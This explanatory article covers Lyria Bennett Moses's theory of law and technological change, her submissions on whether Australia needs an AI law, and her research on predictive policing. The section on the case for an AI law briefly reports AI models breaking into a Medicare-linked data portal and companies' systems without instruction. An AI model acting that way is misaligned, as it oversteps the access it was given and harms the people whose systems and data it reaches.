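# Lyria Bennett Moses on regulating AI amid sociotechnical change

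## What is Lyria Bennett Moses's theory of law and technological change?

Lyria Bennett Moses is a law professor at UNSW Sydney who studies how law should change when technology does. She took degrees in mathematics and law at UNSW, winning the university medal in pure mathematics in 1999, and then a master's and a doctorate in law at Columbia University. In 2007, when she published the two papers that set out the core of her theory, she was a lecturer at UNSW and still working on the doctorate. She later directed the UNSW Allens Hub for Technology, Law and Innovation, a research centre which the university runs with the law firm Allens. An undated UNSW page, *Lyria Bennett Moses*, lists her as director of the hub, professor and Associate Dean (Research). By November 2026 her UNSW profile, *Professor Lyria Bennett Moses*, listed her as Academic Director, Research, in the university's Division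 of Research and Enterprise.

Lyria Bennett Moses argues that new technology causes legal problems in a few recognisable ways, and that most law is unaffected. She therefore thinks lawmakers should address the particular problem and seldom make "technology" itself the target of regulation. Her theory responds to lawyers' long-standing complaint that law falls behind technology, which they made about railways before computers. In 1987 the Australian judge Michael Kirby compared science to a hare and the law to a tortoise. Bennett Moses considers the complaint partly true but considerably exaggerated, and thinks few of the people who make it have asked why new technology causes legal problems at all.

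A few terms recur in her work. Law covers statutes, the rules that agencies make under them, and the common law, which judges build up case by case. Regulation is broader and means any sustained effort to steer other people's behaviour towards a chosen end, with or without a statute. Automated decision-making means using a computer system to make all or part of a decision, whether the system follows hand-written rules or learns from data. Data-driven inference means predicting something about people or events from patterns in data, using machine learning or ordinary statistics.

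### Technology as added capability

The two founding papers, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007) and *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), start from the American philosopher Donald Schön's 1967 definition of technology as any tool, technique, product, process or method "by which human capability is extended". Bennett Moses narrows this to technology that overcomes a physical constraint rather than a legal or self-imposed one. This excludes bureaucracy and law itself, which some philosophers count as technologies. It also excludes tax loopholes, because the lawyers who invent them intend to defeat the rule, whereas the people who built railways were not trying to escape property law.

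In Bennett Moses's theory, law limits what people may do with the abilities technology gives them, so nobody has to decide whether to permit an act until somebody can perform it. Each new capability then brings things, activities and relationships under rules whose drafters never thought of them.

She tests the idea on two technologies that have little in common, in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and railways. IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, let infertile couples have genetically related children, created an industry, and made it possible to test and manipulate embryos outside the body. Railways gave companies a reason to lay track across other people's land and caused new kinds of accident. If such different technologies disrupt the law in similar ways, there is a general pattern to study.

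In 1996, the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to "the law of the horse", a course that would collect every case involving a horse and teach students less than courses in contract and tort would. Bennett Moses accepts this criticism of any field whose cases have only a technology in common, but replies that the cases she collects share a type of legal problem.

### Four kinds of legal problem

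*Recurring Dilemmas* sets out four reasons why people call for legal change when technology changes:

1. Lawmakers may want a special rule for the new conduct, to ban it, restrict it, encourage it or coordinate it.
2. Lawyers cannot tell how an existing rule applies to the new conduct.
3. An existing rule is clear but badly aimed. It catches conduct that its purpose gives no reason to catch, or misses conduct that it ought to catch.
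4. An existing rule rests on a premise that no longer holds.

The call for new rules is the easiest to see. IVF raised worries about health, safety and the social order, and some people wanted governments to regulate or prohibit it. Others wanted governments to promote it, and some governments required health insurers to cover it. The pressing worry with railways was injury. Of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes and about a third had automatic couplers. In 1893 Congress made safety equipment compulsory.

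Early railways show how a new technology can create legal uncertainty. Railway companies bought a right called "way leave" to run track across private land, and no one knew whether it was a property right, which would bind the next owner, or only a contract. English courts eventually held that an agreement to build a railway across someone's land created a property right but an agreement to use an existing railway did not, a result hardly anyone could have predicted. The Illinois Supreme Court treated a rail line as a public thoroughfare, and the railway used that ruling to argue that it had no duty to fence its track. A later decision took the opposite view of what a rail line was, and the railway won both cases.

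The matching IVF case is *Davis v. Davis*, in which a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave the woman custody. The appeal court gave the couple joint control. The Tennessee Supreme Court then held that embryos are neither persons nor property but deserve special respect, and settled the dispute by weighing the parties' interests. Sometimes a new technology makes an existing category ambiguous, as happened with "mother" once one woman could supply the egg and another give birth.

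All legal language is somewhat vague, so Bennett Moses draws on two philosophers to explain what is distinctive about the uncertainty that new technology creates. H.L.A. Hart used the example of the word "vehicle", which clearly covers cars, and a careful drafter can specify whether it also covers bicycles and roller skates. Friedrich Waismann argued that cases can always arise that no drafting would have settled. Uncertainty from unforeseen technology is of Waismann's kind, so a legislator who wrote "mother" into a statute in 1800 made no mistake by failing to account for later technology.

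Even a clear rule can cover too much or too little when technology changes. Companies that carried goods for the public had a duty to deliver them to the customer's premises, and this duty applied to railways even though trains, unlike wagons, could not reach those premises. After IVF was developed, theft law was too narrow in most places to cover taking someone else's embryo, because the law could not treat an embryo as property with a fixed value.

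The last kind of problem is a rule whose justification no longer holds. Property law presumed that a right to cross a neighbour's land was personal to its holder unless the holder owned land nearby. That presumption made little sense for railway companies, which often held such rights far from any land of their own, so courts made an exception for commercial rights. The counterpart in the IVF list is a court's holding that a woman who conceived with another man's sperm through assisted reproduction had committed adultery, even though conception no longer implied sex. A clearer case in *Recurring Dilemmas* is barbed wire. Some American states let farmers recover for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence, which legislators intended to keep the range open for drovers. Cheap wire then let farmers fence everything, and the statutes no longer kept the range open.

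The four kinds overlap. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* presents the rule about rights of way as obsolete, while the companion paper classifies it as badly aimed. The two papers also classify the 1893 railway safety statute differently. In one, it is a new rule for a new danger. In the other, it corrects an old doctrine that left injured employees to bear the risks of their work, which courts had justified by saying workers were best placed to prevent accidents. These inconsistencies matter little because she uses the four headings as prompts for finding problems, not as legal tests.

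### Why most old law survives

Bennett Moses gives as much weight to cases where new technology creates no legal problem as to cases where it does. *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) held that most technological developments do not require the law to catch up. Killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. The 2007 papers give more examples. Traffic rules cover cars with electric windows, though most of the rules were written before such windows existed. A Massachusetts court readily treated a name typed at the end of an email as a signature, since earlier courts had accepted a typed name on a telegram. A murderer's use of email to lure a victim is no more legally interesting than the use of a telephone.

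She concludes that legal problems caused by technological change are "relatively rare and quite specific". She supports "rare" with well-chosen cases, and these papers include no count of such problems. Counting would be hard, because a rule that applies to a new technology without difficulty produces no lawsuit. Still, the burden of proof seems to belong with anyone who says that a technology escapes existing law, and they should be able to name the rule that fails.

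Bennett Moses argues that technological change deserves separate treatment from wars, fashions and moral movements, which also change the law. She says it is harder to foresee than changes in behaviour and its legal problems arrive sooner. The first case about harm to an embryo arose from events in 1973, some five years before the birth of the first IVF baby. Reformers also argue differently when the cause is technological. Opponents of racial segregation said the law had always been wrong, while no one thinks a country needed railway law before it had railways.

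### Why "how should we regulate technology?" is a poor question

Bennett Moses argues that if most law already applies to a new technology, legislators start in the wrong place when they ask how to regulate it. She made this argument in "How to Think about Law, Regulation and Technology" (2013), an article about the problems with treating "technology" as a regulatory target, the thing a rule governs. She returned to it in "Regulating in the Face of Sociotechnical Change", a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* (2017). Sociotechnical change occurs when new technology, together with the ways people use it, changes what people can make, do and relate to.

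The Dutch law professor Ronald Leenes, who builds on Bennett Moses's approach, quotes the chapter's central passage in his textbook *Regulating the new* (2026). In that passage, Bennett Moses asks, "What is the appropriate legal or regulatory response to this new technological possibility?" rather than what regulation a particular technology justifies or how to regulate that technology. More broadly, she asks how existing legal frameworks should change as people create new things, take up new activities and assemble new sociotechnical networks. She calls this "adjusting law and regulation for sociotechnical change".

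The two questions can lead to different answers. Someone who asks how to regulate drones will tend to propose a drone statute, overlooking the laws that already apply to them. Bennett Moses's question requires starting with those laws, and the answer may be to change none of them. The older question also leads scholars to choose topics by fashion. Citing the 2013 article, Leenes complains that legal scholars gather around whatever is newest and leave equally large or larger developments to the traditional fields.

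She also broadened her subject between 2007 and 2017. The early papers deal with what has become practically possible and deliberately exclude changes in habit and custom. The Handbook chapter covers activities both "possible and performed", and networks as well as things. This broader scope is probably more realistic, because a capability may go unused for years and cause legal trouble only when millions of people adopt it. But it also blurs the line between technological change and ordinary social change, and the 2007 defence of the field depended on that distinction.

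Leenes offers a way to test how far governments follow her advice. Google's self-driving car programme and the ride-hailing company Uber both pressed for new rules that would suit them. Legislators largely obliged: almost every American state passed a ride-hailing statute, and the European Union created an approval scheme for automated driving systems. Neither outcome proves that new rules were needed, and Leenes says lawmakers tend to skip that question. He also finds a gap in the approach itself, which holds that the context of use matters more than the technology but does not tell a regulator which features of the context to examine. A regulator needs some method for working out, for example, that a self-driving car's lack of a driver is relevant but its brand and colour are not.

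### Who should adjust the law, and when

*Recurring Dilemmas* does contain a method, in the form of a seven-step checklist:

1. List the things, activities and relationships that the technology makes possible, and any that it displaces.
2. Ask whether any of them calls for a ban or a restriction.
3. List the existing rules and, as far as possible, their purposes.
4. Ask of each rule whether its justification depends on something that has now disappeared, or on the absence of something that now exists.
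5. Ask whether each rule applies to each new item, and note the doubtful cases.
6. Where a rule does not apply, ask whether its purpose suggests that it should.
7. Where a rule does apply, ask whether its purpose supports that.

Bennett Moses admits that working through the list rigorously could take "a professional life-time", and that people who disagree about a rule's purpose will reach different answers. The list may be most useful for exposing lawmakers who cite new technology as a pretext for changing a rule they never liked.

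Bennett Moses thinks several institutions should share this work, because no drafter can foresee enough. A legislature can set a fairly general goal and leave the operational detail to a specialist agency, which can revise its rules faster than a parliament can amend a statute. Judges can interpret rules in light of their purposes. But she does not go nearly as far as Guido Calabresi, the American scholar who proposed that courts should in effect repeal outdated statutes. She thinks obsolete rules are too small a share of the problem to justify the extra judicial power. Law reform bodies deal with what remains, especially new situations that no existing rule covers.

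Bennett Moses relied on the American *Chevron* doctrine to show how agencies could clear up uncertainty quickly. Under that doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so judges in the United States now have the last word on such ambiguities, which is a slower way to resolve them. Her general case for delegation does not depend on the doctrine.

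She is cautious about timing. *Agents of Change*, her 2011 article on how the law copes with technological change, illustrates this with two examples she often uses. A country needs railway law only once it has track, and courts don't have to address the two meanings of "mother" until the two roles can separate. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* adds that legislatures move slowly, so a statute passed while the technology is still changing may work badly. It also cites the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein, who argues that some signs in how a technology spreads make early action more urgent.

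The two considerations conflict, and the British scholar David Collingridge explained why in 1980. Early on, nobody can predict what a technology will do to society, and by the time the harm is plain, the technology is too embedded to control easily. Waiting makes sense when the problem is an unclear definition, which courts can repair later, but much less sense when the harm can't be undone.

### Where other scholars depart from the theory

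The American law professors Rebecca Crootof and BJ Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, take the approach closest to Bennett Moses's. They cite her 2007 work when they define technology, and they agree that existing law can deal with most new technology most of the time. But they sort the problems differently, into three kinds of uncertainty about whether and how a rule applies, whether it still achieves its aims, and which institution should decide.

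Their example is a speed limit applied to a self-driving car. A court may first have to decide whether a limit written for human drivers covers the car. Whether it should cover the car depends on the limit's purpose. A limit that allows for slow human reactions may be pointless for a self-driving car, but one that saves fuel is still useful. Someone then has to decide whether the response should come from a court, a legislature or a road safety agency that knows little about robots.

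Two of these changes matter. Bennett Moses treats institutions as part of the solution, whereas Crootof and Ard treat uncertainty about institutions as a separate legal problem. That seems an improvement, since she concedes in her own paper that agencies cannot resolve a conflict over who has jurisdiction. Crootof and Ard also add a step. Before choosing a remedy, lawmakers should notice whether they lean towards permitting a technology or towards precaution, because the choice decides whether the people who profit from it or the people it harms must fight for new rules. On this view, a finding that existing law is adequate is never quite neutral, and her checklist does not address this.

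Margot Kaminski, another American law professor, argues in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene* (2023) that policymakers write rules with a typical setting in mind, and that sociotechnical change can alter the setting until the rules no longer serve their goals. This closely resembles Bennett Moses's account of rules whose premises no longer hold, and the 2007 papers likewise describe new technology as upsetting a balance that lawmakers had struck. But Kaminski's argument extends beyond individual rules. Someone who checked a privacy statute one rule at a time could approve every rule and still miss that the statute as a whole was no longer balanced. Kaminski also attributes the disruption to the social use of technology, which fits the Handbook chapter better than the early papers.

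Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, applies the idea to AI policy. In *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), he describes two ways of thinking that keep the field in silos. One considers AI applications individually, and the other examines how AI affects existing legal fields and doctrines. He wants policymakers also to ask how, when and why AI applications produce patterns of sociotechnical change. He means this question to complement the other two approaches, whereas Bennett Moses means hers to replace the question about technology. A fair part of her own method also fits the second way of thinking, because she examines existing rules one at a time.

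Maas's 2025 book on global AI governance keeps sociotechnical change as one of its three lenses. In his October 2026 review of the book, *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the Singapore-based legal scholar Simon Chesterman accepts the modest premise that Maas shares with Bennett Moses, that AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities the law already reaches. The gaps are specific, such as maritime law that long defined a ship as "manned" and traffic law that makes it an offence to leave a car unattended. Chesterman objects that Maas writes constantly of what "we" should do, while a small number of companies have the power to decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. He directs this objection at Maas, but it also applies to Bennett Moses, because she asks what the appropriate response is and assigns the task of finding it to legislatures, agencies, courts and law reform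 bodies.

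## Does she think Australia should have a law about AI?

Bennett Moses opposes a general AI statute for Australia, meaning one law that defines "artificial intelligence" and attaches duties to whatever fits the definition. But she wants Parliament to pass a good deal of new law, fixing the statutes on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and government decisions so that they work properly whether someone uses AI or does the same thing by other means.

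She took this position in three joint submissions from the UNSW Allens Hub. In April 2022 she signed *Submission on Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation* (2022), which answered questions from the prime minister's department, with Felicity Bell, Janina Boughey, Justine Rogers and Simon Michael Taylor. She signed *Supporting Responsible AI* (2023), sent to the industry department in July 2023, with Katharine Kemp, Annabelle Lee, Kayleen Manwaring and Rob Nicholls. In May 2024 she, Kemp, Jackie Leach Scully and Shohini Sengupta signed the Hub's joint submission with the university's Disability Innovation Institute to a Senate inquiry into AI (UNSW Allens Hub, 2024). Each time the signatories gave their own views as researchers, not the university's.

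The Hub prepared the 2023 submission with the Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab) at UNSW's business school. The signatories disclosed that the school and outside partners, primarily Google, fund RegLab. Google has an obvious interest in whether Australia passes an AI law, but the money probably doesn't explain the argument. Bennett Moses published it in 2013 and repeated it without RegLab in 2022, and the 2023 signatories also asked for privacy and consumer rules that Google would have little reason to welcome.

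### Harms that do not need AI

In 2023 the industry department asked whether people agreed with the definitions in its discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. Bennett Moses and her colleagues replied that no definition of AI is right for every purpose. A definition that suits a university course may not suit a statute, where it has to match whatever causes the harm. They went through the harms that the department associated with AI and concluded that none of them matched the department's definition.

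An organisation can treat a group unfairly whether it relies on machine learning, ordinary statistics or a stereotype. According to the 2024 submission, people discriminate too, and the main difference is that legislation deals better with human discrimination. If a duty applied only to AI, a firm could escape it by going back to an older statistical model with the same bias.

Errors also occur at scale without AI. Robodebt, the government scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, ran on rules that people had written. The department's definition left out even expert systems, which apply hand-written rules to reach a conclusion. By 2024 Bennett Moses and her co-signatories were also arguing that AI makes errors more likely in some settings and less likely in others, so a law aimed only at AI errors could increase the total number of errors. A hospital might, for example, keep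 a less accurate manual process because it carried fewer legal duties.

The argument about opacity is similar. Whatever the technology, anyone who buys a complex system needs to know roughly how it works, but sellers often keep this secret for commercial reasons. People who ask whether AI made a decision about them probably also want to know if a simpler program did.

Disinformation is older than AI as well. People write it and networks spread it, though AI speeds up the writing and helps with the targeting. In 2024 the signatories complained that separate committees were considering foreign interference, digital platforms, social media and generative AI, and that this hid the common problem. They advised the Senate to move slowly and cited India as a warning. Its government had tightened internet rules in response to fake news during the Covid-19 pandemic, but political parties still used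 deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings made with AI) and were targeted by them.

The least convincing comparison concerns self-harm. The 2023 signatories point out that a programmer could write a few lines of ordinary code that urge users to kill themselves whenever they type certain words. But few people would confide in such a program for months, as some do in a chatbot. AI may still increase a harm that can happen without it. The argument works well as advice on where a rule's boundary should lie, but less well as advice on which harms are urgent.

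Bennett Moses also expects any definition of AI to become outdated. Lawmakers do not even agree on what to regulate. In the conference abstract *Getting to safe and responsible AI*, she notes that some frameworks cover AI, others algorithms and others automation, which "are not all precisely the same thing". The European Union's experience supports her. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques that included statistical methods. The final Act of 2024 dropped the list and defines AI systems as those that infer how to produce their outputs. This wording should last longer, but it leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover another Robodebt.

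### The European ban on subliminal manipulation

In their 2022 submission on the draft AI Act, Bennett Moses and her co-signatories objected to limiting rules to AI. Article 5(1)(a) of the draft prohibited the sale or use of "an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. They said it was difficult to see any justification for restricting the ban to AI systems. Harming people by manipulating them without their awareness is just as wrong when it is done with a film that someone edited by hand. They made the same objection to the draft's risk assessments, which they thought high-risk activities should require with or without AI. They attributed the limit to the Commission's brief, which was to regulate "AI".

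The EU adopted a broader Article 5(1)(a) in 2024. It now also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, protects groups as well as individuals, and applies to significant harm of any kind. But it still applies only to AI systems, so the criticism from 2022 remains valid. Other EU laws narrow the gap in practice by forbidding subliminal techniques in television and video advertising and restricting unfair commercial practices generally.

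### Technology neutrality and technical standards

Technology neutrality means drafting a law so that it keeps serving its purpose as technology changes. For Bennett Moses it is a matter of degree, and the 2022 submission uses car safety to explain why. A legislature that wants safer cars has at least three options:

- It can require cars to be "safe". This will not go out of date, but it is too vague to be effective.
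- It can require particular safety devices. Manufacturers will know what to do, but the rule will not allow for better devices that engineers invent later.
- It can require cars to stop within a certain time. This looks neutral, but it counts against a car that uses AI to spot hazards earlier and could therefore take longer to stop without being any less safe.

Drafters can only try to match a law's wording to its goal as closely as possible. Bennett Moses and her colleagues think many definitions of AI are unsuitable for legislation because they implicitly refer to the technology of a particular time.

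She takes a different view of technical standards, the detailed specifications that organisations usually follow by choice. She helps write them through IT-043, the AI committee of Standards Australia, the national standards body. IT-043 contributes to SC 42, the joint AI committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Australians also work on standards at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, which in 2022 was developing a standard on algorithmic bias.

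These standards are specifically about AI. ISO 42001, for example, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, though it belongs to a larger family of management standards that are not about AI. Having standards specific to AI is consistent with her theory because a statute sets a goal for everybody, while a standard helps an organisation meet that goal with a particular technology. If a standard defines AI too narrowly, some organisations go without guidance but still have the same legal duties.

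The 2023 submission also proposes that official guidance could name an international standard and treat compliance with it as compliance with a particular legal requirement. This would solve the problem that "safe" is vague, but it would also give considerable power to whoever writes the standard. Consumer groups usually cannot pay staff to attend international meetings, as large companies can. In both 2023 and 2024, Bennett Moses and her co-signatories therefore asked the government to fund civil society groups to take part. Without that money, industry could end up writing much of the law's practical content. The 2023 signatories already distrusted codes that industry writes for itself, because the disinformation codes had progressed slowly. They preferred mandatory codes that regulators, companies and other affected groups design together.

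### What she would change instead

She is not arguing that existing law is enough. The 2023 submission identifies gaps in four areas of law and says that a more comprehensive list would require a full audit.

An organisation can avoid a claim of direct discrimination by removing a variable such as race or sex from its data, even if the other variables produce much the same unequal result. Removing the variable also makes it harder to test for that result. If someone then complains of indirect discrimination, the organisation can argue that it was reasonable to rely on a system that is useful overall. Bennett Moses and her colleagues want the law to specify what testing an organisation must do whenever data-driven inference, including ordinary statistics as well as machine learning, contributes to a decision about a person.

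Their example from consumer law is manipulation without lying. Some insurers set prices based on what they think each customer will pay. A firm can estimate this from details such as how long a person spends reading the terms and conditions, and charge more to people who seem unlikely to switch. Some websites also use "dark patterns", designs that exploit predictable weaknesses in how people choose. In 2023, Australian law prohibited misleading conduct but had no general ban on unfair trading practices that would cover manipulation without deception.

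Their privacy proposals would require organisations to use personal information fairly and reasonably even when people have consented. The proposals would also extend the Privacy Act to small businesses and let people go to court without waiting for the privacy regulator. In administrative law, they say statutes that let computers make official decisions should also require testing and explanations.

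The signatories also want government departments to use their buying power by refusing any contract that keeps crucial details of a system secret when the system's decisions affect people. They expected purchasing rules to have much more effect than AI ethics principles, because organisations can ignore the principles without consequence.

Both the 2023 and 2024 submissions quote a Swiss position paper as a guide to the overall approach. It rejects a general "AI law" or "algorithm law" and recommends "the selective adaptation of existing laws". The paper was a proposal, not Swiss policy, but in February 2025 the Swiss government similarly decided to amend its laws mainly sector by sector.

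The drawback is that Parliament would have a lot of work to do, amending several large statutes that different departments administer. The 2023 signatories complained that the government was already running many overlapping consultations, and they asked for a plan to stage the reforms. Supporters of a single AI Act can fairly say that one bill is easier to pass than several.

### Where she accepts technology-specific law

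Technology-specific law is law whose scope depends on a definition of a technology. Bennett Moses accepts it when the technology itself is the problem. The 2023 submission gives the example of human cloning. Australia could not sensibly have banned human clones, because identical twins are clones. The ethical objection was to certain techniques for making clones, so Parliament had to define and prohibit those techniques.

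She and her co-signatories would ban biometric systems that identify people en masse and weapons that automate the decision to kill. They would also ban relying mainly on AI to make decisions where this would replace careful human judgement and could cause significant harm or burden human rights.

The submission supports labels on AI-generated images and a right for people to know when they are dealing with a machine. The labels are harder to reconcile with the rest of the submission, which describes fake photographs as an old problem and deepfakes as only the latest version. A rule against passing off any fake image as real would fit her reasoning better.

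### Australian policy from 2024 to July 2026

In September 2024, four months after the last of the three submissions, the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* reported that the proposals paper included a definition of high-risk AI and three options for legislation. The government could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or pass a single AI Act. Amending existing laws was closest to what Bennett Moses had recommended, though even this option would have applied the guardrails specifically to AI.

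In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the Australian government rejected a standalone AI law, which the former minister Ed Husic had pushed for, Canberra Daily reported in *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. Under the plan, existing laws would cover AI, and A$29.9 million would pay for an AI Safety Institute to monitor the risks. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, was still promising to rely on "laws that already exist and are strengthened where they need to be", according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament.

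This sounds very like Bennett Moses's position, but how close it is depends on how much Parliament strengthens the older statutes. Her case against an AI Act assumes that Parliament will rewrite them. If it doesn't, the gaps she and her co-signatories listed will stay open, with no AI Act to cover any of them.

Days later the government changed course. On 15 July 2026, in a speech at the University of Sydney titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese announced mandatory "Australian Standards for AI". Despite the name, these will be legislation, not technical standards. They will govern where companies build large data centres and how much power and water they use, and will give artists control over the use of their work in AI training. Albanese aimed to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027 and said the government would not try to legislate for every risk.

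White & Case's *Australian AI Update* took the announcement as a sign that the government now thinks AI needs purpose-built regulation, while Lander & Rogers called the plans more targeted than the 2024 guardrails. Lander & Rogers seem more accurate about the July proposals, which deal with particular problems such as water use. Bennett Moses's question about scope still applies to them, since Albanese spoke at one point of "large AI data centres" and elsewhere of large data centres in general. On her reasoning, the general wording is better because a data centre that streams films can strain a town's water supply as badly as one that trains AI.

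### The case for an AI law

Events soon strengthened the case for rules aimed at AI itself. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that in June one of its models had broken into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The model did not reach sensitive personal data, according to Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026), but OpenAI models had also broken into outside companies' systems. None of the three submissions discusses a model that breaks into computers without anyone telling it to.

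Some Australian organisations already thought that AI needed separate treatment. The Gradient Institute, which researches responsible AI, initially took a position close to Bennett Moses's. In its *Policy submission on the regulation of AI and automated decision making* (2022), it recommended that regulation not, in general, target the technology itself. But the institute has also argued that advanced AI is exceptional. The Australian Academy of Science has supported an AI Act.

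The breach shows why someone might think advanced AI is exceptional. With most tools, a person decides what to do and the law can hold that person responsible, but an AI agent can take harmful steps that neither its developer nor its user asked for. The danger then comes from how the developer trained, tested and secured the model, and the developer is best placed to fix it before release. Better discrimination or consumer law would do little to reduce that danger.

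The government moved quickly in this direction. A joint select committee of Parliament had been working since August, and its remit included whether existing laws were adequate, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that in October the committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies and to give security agencies early access to new models.

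On 10 November Albanese announced binding duties for frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and a regulator with the power to penalise them. The companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep them secure throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly. He also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. Some of these only commit the government to consider a measure, such as criminal penalties for the worst violations, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Another possible measure is an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm.

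The committee's final report followed later that month with more than 40 recommendations, and Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted that none was yet law. The new duties were also still a plan in early December 2026, and the government intends to include them in the Australian Standards bill.

Bennett Moses's own test might allow such duties. If the problem is that developers can lose control of very capable models, a law about those developers and models has roughly the right target, as the cloning ban did. But a more general law might also work. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney who has written with Bennett Moses, compared the proposals to workplace safety law, under which unreasonable conduct brings a civil penalty and reckless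 disregard for safety can bring criminal charges. A similar duty could apply to anyone who releases a dangerous automated system, and Parliament would not have to decide which models count as "frontier", a line that will move as cheaper models improve.

Bennett Moses does not appear to have replied publicly to the Gradient Institute or the Academy. Her latest known statement on whether Australia should have an AI law is the May 2024 submission, so it is unclear whether she would support the duties for frontier companies.

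## What has she found about algorithms in policing, security and government decisions?

Bennett Moses wants lawmakers to repair particular laws, which requires finding out what goes wrong when particular institutions rely on computers. She has done much of that work with Janet Chan, a UNSW criminologist who studies how police take up new technology. They argue that even an accurate prediction can be a bad basis for a decision. In her research on government decisions, Bennett Moses adds that a computer system can do great harm with simple arithmetic, without predicting anything.

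### Three tests for a data tool

Bennett Moses and Chan (2014), in *Using Big Data for Legal and Law Enforcement Decisions*, judge such tools by their effectiveness, acceptability and appropriateness.

A tool is effective if it leads to better decisions. Software can predict well. In one contest to forecast whether the US Supreme Court would uphold or reverse lower-court rulings, a simple machine-learning model was right in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for elite lawyers and law professors, though they did about equally well on the votes of individual justices. But large datasets also produce misleading correlations. If fire records include the damage and the number of fire engines but not the size of the fire, fire engines will seem to cause damage. Acting on a pattern can also destroy it. If police watched people with tattoos because tattoos correlated with crime, people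 would get fewer tattoos, but crime would not fall.

A tool's acceptability depends on whether its intended users will adopt it, and for what. Earlier tools rarely changed a profession as their designers hoped. The designers of a sentencing database in New South Wales wanted more consistent sentences, but it ended up supporting a consistent approach to sentencing, which suited how judges already reasoned. Police in Richmond, Virginia, began using crime predictions in 2003 and dropped them when a new administration took over. Bennett Moses and Chan therefore expected commanders to like predictive tools more than patrol officers, who would use only what suited them.

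Appropriateness covers legality, accountability and transparency. The best example is Virginia's parole system, which gave sex offenders points for factors that correlated with reoffending, including the sex of the victim. Men who had abused boys reoffended more often, so they stayed in prison longer. The American scholar Bernard Harcourt showed that such a policy can leave girls in more danger than boys. Suppose there are 100 offenders of each kind, and 12 per cent of those who abused boys would reoffend if free, against 10 per cent of those who abused girls. If the policy keeps 50 of the first group in prison but only 10 of the second, those who are free would be expected to commit six new offences against boys and nine against girls.

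The policy could be discriminatory even if the statistics behind it were sound. People could at least object to it, because Virginia's points were public. With a more complex model, the same unequal treatment might go unnoticed.

The three tests can conflict, and they include no rule for resolving those conflicts. For example, publishing a police model helps people challenge it but also helps offenders avoid it. Bennett Moses and Chan suggest that limited auditing may sometimes be better than full publication, and they leave the balance to be decided in each setting.

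### How a crime forecast becomes a patrol

In *Algorithmic prediction in policing*, Bennett Moses and Chan (2018) examine software that forecasts where and when crime will happen. Police enter the type, place and time of each recorded crime. The program divides a map into small areas and estimates the risk in each, and commanders send patrols to the riskiest. PredPol, once the most widely used such product in the United States, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks and marked boxes about 500 feet across. The data officers record on those patrols can then go into the next forecast.

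The paper identifies several assumptions in this process:

- The data are accurate. Police only know about some crimes, and in UNSW Law's *Predictive policing* Bennett Moses said that forecasts work better for burglary than for domestic violence, which victims under-report.
- Past patterns will continue.
- Whatever the model leaves out does not matter.
- Some information, such as location, matters more than the rest. A map of risky places also steers police towards sending a patrol, when better locks might prevent more burglaries.

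If the data is inaccurate, the software's predictions may reflect where police have been rather than where crime occurs. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* describes a simulation of this problem using drug crime in Oakland, California. Health data suggested that drug use was widespread across the city, but the drug crime in police records was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the places they were already over-policing.

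Bennett Moses and Chan also found that media coverage implied that the software reduced crime, often without independent, peer-reviewed evidence. Two controlled evaluations were available by 2016, when their paper first appeared online, but the results conflicted. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* covers three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent, England, and compares an aftershock model with maps made by human analysts. The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Patrols that followed the model reduced crime by an average of 7.4 per cent, while patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no significant effect. Several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

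RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* tested a different model, which the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built themselves. Over seven months in 2012, three districts used the forecasts and three relied on ordinary crime maps. Property crime did not fall significantly more in the districts with forecasts. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, because it covered so few districts and commanders did not always follow the plan. Together the two evaluations give more support to Bennett Moses and Chan's call for more independent testing than to any conclusion about whether the software works.

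Even software that works can make police less accountable. Police should be able to explain why they searched one street and not another. An officer who says the software's map marked the street has not explained much, and the department can add little if it doesn't understand the program. Bennett Moses and Chan call this an accountability gap.

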